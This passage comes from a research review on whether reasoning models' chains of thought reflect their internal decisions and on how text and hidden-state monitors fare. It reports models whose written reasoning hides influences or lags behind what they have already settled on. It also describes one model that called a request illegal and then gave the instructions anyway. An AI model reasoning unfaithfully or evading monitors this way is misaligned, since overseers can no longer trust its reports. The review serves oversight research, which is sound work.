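Results on easy and hard questions differ sharply for DeepSeek-R1 but much less for GPT-OSS, whose gap on hard questions is still about half its gap on easy ones. So the result depends on the model as well as the difficulty, as Scalena and colleagues also found for the commitment boundary.

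Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when it continues as if the question were open although the answer can already be read from the model's internal state. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe's confidence was over 90 percent before the reasoning began, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. These results don't show concealment, though the word "performative" may suggest it. Some gap between the probe and the monitor is unavoidable on easy questions, because a model that can recall a fact at once still needs some text to state it, and the monitor was instructed to wait until the text indicated an answer.

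Another question, about the output of a line of Python 3 code, came much closer to a garden path. The probe's prediction was at first the output that Python 2 would give, and its confidence rose to 90 percent. At step 38 the difference in Python 3 came up in the model's text, and the text and the probe's prediction both switched to another answer. As with the car-wash question, though, the decisive information had been in the prompt from the start.

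If models only acted out their reasoning, they would backtrack just as often when the answer was already fixed. Boppana and colleagues tested this on 522 of DeepSeek-R1's MMLU-Redux responses. In 215 of them, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90 percent throughout. These responses contained 2 expressions of backtracking, reconsideration or sudden realization per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the rest. The abstract says that such moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief, which overstates a difference of about two to one. Backtracking still carries some information about whether the model was undecided.

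It is much less clear whether a particular "wait" marks the moment the belief changes. Boppana and colleagues looked for shifts of at least 20 percentage points in the probe's leading answer within ten steps of each such expression. In DeepSeek-R1's MMLU-Redux responses, reconsiderations were twice as common after a shift as elsewhere, but this didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond. In GPT-OSS, the expressions tended to come before the shifts. The results also changed substantially with the window size and threshold, so the researchers claim a link only at the level of whole responses.

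### What a probe picks up

A probe that predicts a model's final answer may be detecting the next name the model will write rather than a decision. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, point out that just before a model writes the name of any candidate answer, its hidden state has to contain that name. They trained two probes of the same kind, one to predict the next candidate the model would mention and the other to predict its final answer, and tested both just before the model mentioned a wrong candidate. On synthetic logic puzzles with Qwen3.5-4B, the probes identified the next mention 96.6 percent of the time but the final answer only 22.1 percent, when chance was 18.6 percent.

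Han and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions, using an attention probe that covered all the reasoning so far, and could read the final answer much more easily than the next mention. That setup is closer to the one in *Reasoning Theater*, so the puzzle result doesn't overturn the finding about easy questions. But they changed the model, task, probe and positions all at once, so they can't tell which change reversed the result. A probe's readings of the final answer and the next mention need to be compared in each new setting before anyone treats its output as a commitment.

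*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most widely applicable figure on timing. Across nine models and seven sets of problems, internal commitment and the written answer agreed on 61.9 percent of steps. A model counted as committed once its hidden state gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3, and the text counted as having reached the answer once it contained the correct answer. This figure also needs care, because the measure misses commitments to wrong answers, which matter most for oversight. In addition, on one set of questions, Qwen2.5 scored 0.895 with 7 billion parameters, 0.193 with 14 billion and 0.897 with 32 billion, which looks more like an artifact of the method than an effect of size.

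### Predicting what a model will do

For safety, predicting a model's behavior is often more important than predicting its answer to a quiz question. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, gave harmful requests to open reasoning models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and tried to predict from the chain of thought whether the final response would comply or refuse. The text could be misleading. In one chain, the model wrote that the request was illegal and that it shouldn't answer, then gave the instructions anyway.

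A simple probe on the hidden states predicted safe responses better than models or people reading the text. On one set of requests, the probe had an F1 score of 69, compared with 52 for GPT-4.1-nano, 44 for a text classifier trained for the task, and 27 for random guessing. F1 combines the share of safe responses a method finds with the share of its safe predictions that are correct. The probe also beat seven graduate students on a smaller test. Students who had studied 100 labeled examples did worse than those who hadn't, apparently because they picked up on irrelevant features such as the length of the text.

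The probe's advantage is less consistent on a second measure, which covers all possible cutoffs for calling a response safe. On this measure, a text classifier did slightly better than the probe on one of the DeepSeek-distilled models and clearly better on another (61 against 54).

When Chan and colleagues applied the probe to unfinished reasoning chains, its F1 score rose steadily from about 50 with no reasoning to between 75 and 80 with the full chain. They judged that the probe needs about half the chain to be reliable. The starting score suggests that much of the signal comes from the request itself, since some requests are more likely to be refused. The result may not apply to a well-trained model with a hidden aim, because these models had no further safety training after learning to reason, and refusal is only one kind of behavior.

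### How much the text tells a monitor

Korbak and colleagues' argument suggests that monitoring should work best when the model can't reach its answer without writing. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested this on tasks such as medical diagnosis. They removed one fact about the patient, such as sex, and measured how often the model still got the right diagnosis. This gives a minimum for how often the fact influenced the correct answers:

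minimum influence = [P(right with the fact) − P(right without it)] / P(right with the fact)

monitorability = share of chains that mention the influence / minimum influence, up to a maximum of 1

Suppose a model is right 50 percent of the time when it knows the patient's sex and 40 percent when it doesn't. Sex then influenced at least 20 percent of the correct answers. If only 2 percent of the chains of thought for correct answers mention that influence, the score is 2 divided by 20, or 0.1.

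The researchers then kept only the cases where the model had less than a 1 percent chance of answering correctly without reasoning. In these cases, sex still influenced at least 19 percent of the correct answers and a clinical attribute at least 24 percent, but the written reasoning almost never mentioned either. The model may need the reasoning for one part of a task, such as converting laboratory values, while another factor affects the answer without appearing in the text. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work better for behavior that itself takes many consecutive steps of reasoning, which might include a complicated act of sabotage but would not include a slight bias toward one diagnosis.

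A monitor can also fail when it has all the information it needs. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, had three OpenAI models judge other models' analyses of security flaws in code. The judges saw the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. For one model's analyses, their majority verdict matched the human label 42 percent of the time, while always choosing the most common label would have matched it 53 percent of the time. Across the analyses from three models, the judges marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. In one case they unanimously accepted a claim about a buffer overflow that two human experts rejected, an error that reading the text earlier would not have prevented.

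Korbak and colleagues urged developers to measure monitorability and publish the results, and some now do. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares a new model, Beam, with GLM-5.3-Flash on public tests by Guan and colleagues. The score is the share of real cases that a monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it doesn't flag, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero. Some of the tests change the prompt and check whether the monitor can detect the effect on the model's behavior. These tests use one set of responses to choose the questions and another to compute the score, because otherwise they would favor questions where chance had exaggerated the effect.

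### When early settling is harmless

Early settling is often harmless because most answers that models settle on early in standard problems are right. When Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe reached 95 percent confidence, the model kept 97 percent of its accuracy on MMLU-Redux and wrote 68 percent fewer tokens. A lag in the text also matters little if a monitor reads the whole chain before anyone acts on the answer.

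Text that a model writes after settling on an answer can still be useful to a reader. The validity of a proof doesn't depend on when the model decided on its conclusion, and the experts who rejected the claim about the buffer overflow didn't need to know when the model had come to believe it. The text may also contain information that is missing from the answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a monitor that read only the final answers would have missed 55.4 percent of the cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the influence of a misleading hint. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), Guan and colleagues found that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor. Cutting off the part that no longer affects the answer could therefore remove information that a monitor would use.

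Text that weighs three options at length can't establish that the model was undecided when it wrote it, so a reader may trust the conclusion more than they should.

### Reasoning in stages

Many systems divide their work into stages. One model call writes a plan, another turns it into a draft, and a third reviews the draft and sends it back if necessary. An early mistake can then spread further than in a single chain of thought, because each stage starts from the previous stage's text. If the stages share one conversation, later calls can also attend to the states of all the earlier text.

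Research on early commitment suggests three safeguards for language models: checking the work before the model settles on an answer, monitoring hidden states as well as text, and giving the reviewer a context that leaves out the rejected version. Researchers have tested hidden-state monitoring directly and leaving out the rejected version in part. The case for checking early is still mostly an inference.

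### Checking before the answer settles

This proposal comes largely from the sentence studies, in which people had more trouble repairing a misreading the longer they had held it. Early errors also did harm in the altered chains of thought and the bridge puzzles, which adds some indirect support.

A system would first need to detect when the answer is about to settle. Scalena and colleagues trained probes to detect whether a model had no guess, a temporary guess or its final one. On MATH-500, the probe signaled a final guess within two sentences after the model reached it in 92 percent of gpt-oss-20b's reasoning chains and 98 percent of Qwen3-14B's, but only 62 percent of Gemma's. On other tasks, it fired too early in up to 21 percent of chains. The researchers used this signal to stop the reasoning. An early check would be better served by the temporary-guess signal, since the model can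 still change its answer at that stage.

In the 215 responses where DeepSeek-R1's answer was readable with high confidence from the start, a reviewer would have had no earlier point to check and nothing to read except the question. At best, a staged system could examine the plan and its assumptions before anyone writes a draft. A proper test would run the same reviewer before and after the boundary and count how many answers it corrected and spoiled each time. No published experiment seems to have done this.

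### Reading hidden states as well as text

The experiments by Boppana and by Chan directly support this proposal, at least for open models and narrow predictions. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, 11.8 percent of the responses that followed a misleading hint acknowledged it in neither the reasoning nor the answer, so no one could catch these cases by reading the text. The paper suggests using probes for them, but their effectiveness there is an assumption.

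The advantage of probes depends on the task. When Li, Ma and colleagues used them to detect whether a security analysis contained steps such as tracing the flow of data, classifiers that read only the text did about as well. This is unsurprising, because the model had just processed the same text. Reading hidden states is worthwhile when they contain something the text leaves out, such as an answer the model hasn't stated yet.

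A simple rule would flag a chain of thought when the probe predicts an answer with high confidence but the text still seems to leave the question open. This would flag many correct answers on easy questions, so the rule would be better kept for questions where an error would have serious consequences. Each stage would also need its own probe, because a separate model that receives only the draft doesn't get the hidden states behind it.

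For now, the proposal is practical mainly for developers and people who run open models. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives users only summaries of its models' reasoning, while Anthropic has a setting that returns the raw text. It also describes monitoring of internal activations as still at the research stage.

Another option is to make the text more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) trained models to strengthen the statistical link between their reasoning and their output. This restored most or all of the lost monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become uninformative. In other models, it also helped both text monitors and probes predict unsafe behavior. *Drop the Act* (2026) used a probe to filter performative reasoning out of the training data, and the measured rate of such reasoning on coding problems fell from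 27 to 8 percent. However, the model solved 18.3 percent of the problems in the final test, compared with 21.4 percent after ordinary training. Korbak and colleagues warn that directly training the reasoning can make it a less faithful record of how the model decides, so these methods need testing on behavior that the model has an incentive to hide.

### A clean context for the reviewer

Ding argues that removing text is a stronger intervention than appending a correction, which suggests that a rejected draft should not stay in context. The best evidence for this concerns the model that writes the next draft. Cheng and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B revise its own answers repeatedly, with the previous attempt in context each time, and its accuracy fell from round to round. Taking a majority vote over independent attempts steadily improved accuracy.

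They also tried cleaning up an incorrect draft before reusing it. In one method, the model first wrote a general strategy without seeing the draft, then kept only the draft steps that seemed correct and useful. On hard science questions, GPT-OSS-20B scored 47 percent with no draft, 17 percent with an incorrect draft and 44 percent with a filtered one. Filtering recovered less of the loss on a set of competition problems, where the corresponding scores were 59, 21 and 46 percent. Having the model rewrite the draft worked better there, at 62 percent. Both methods at least double the computation required, and both rely on the model to judge which steps are wrong.

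The evidence that a clean context helps reviewers is weaker. A reviewer has to see the draft it is judging, so a clean context here means one without the conversation that produced the draft. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documents and scripts and compared several ways of finding them. Review in a new session had an F1 score of 28.6 percent, against 27.1 percent for a single review in the original session, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.26). It clearly beat a second review in the original session, which scored 21.7 percent. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) notes that the new session also hid the user's original request, so even the small difference may not come from removing the conversation alone. Neither paper tested the exact proposal by comparing reviews of a revised draft with and without the rejected version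 in view.

Changing the reviewer may matter more than cleaning its context. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model reviewing its own answers found the most errors but also rejected 35 percent of the correct answers, and overall accuracy didn't significantly improve. Only 15 percent of its rejections led to a repair, compared with 43 percent for a reviewer from a different model family. Rejecting correct answers did little damage because the model, when told to revise them, kept 15 of 18 and changed the other three to wrong ones. A model that complied more readily with its reviewer would have lost more correct answers.
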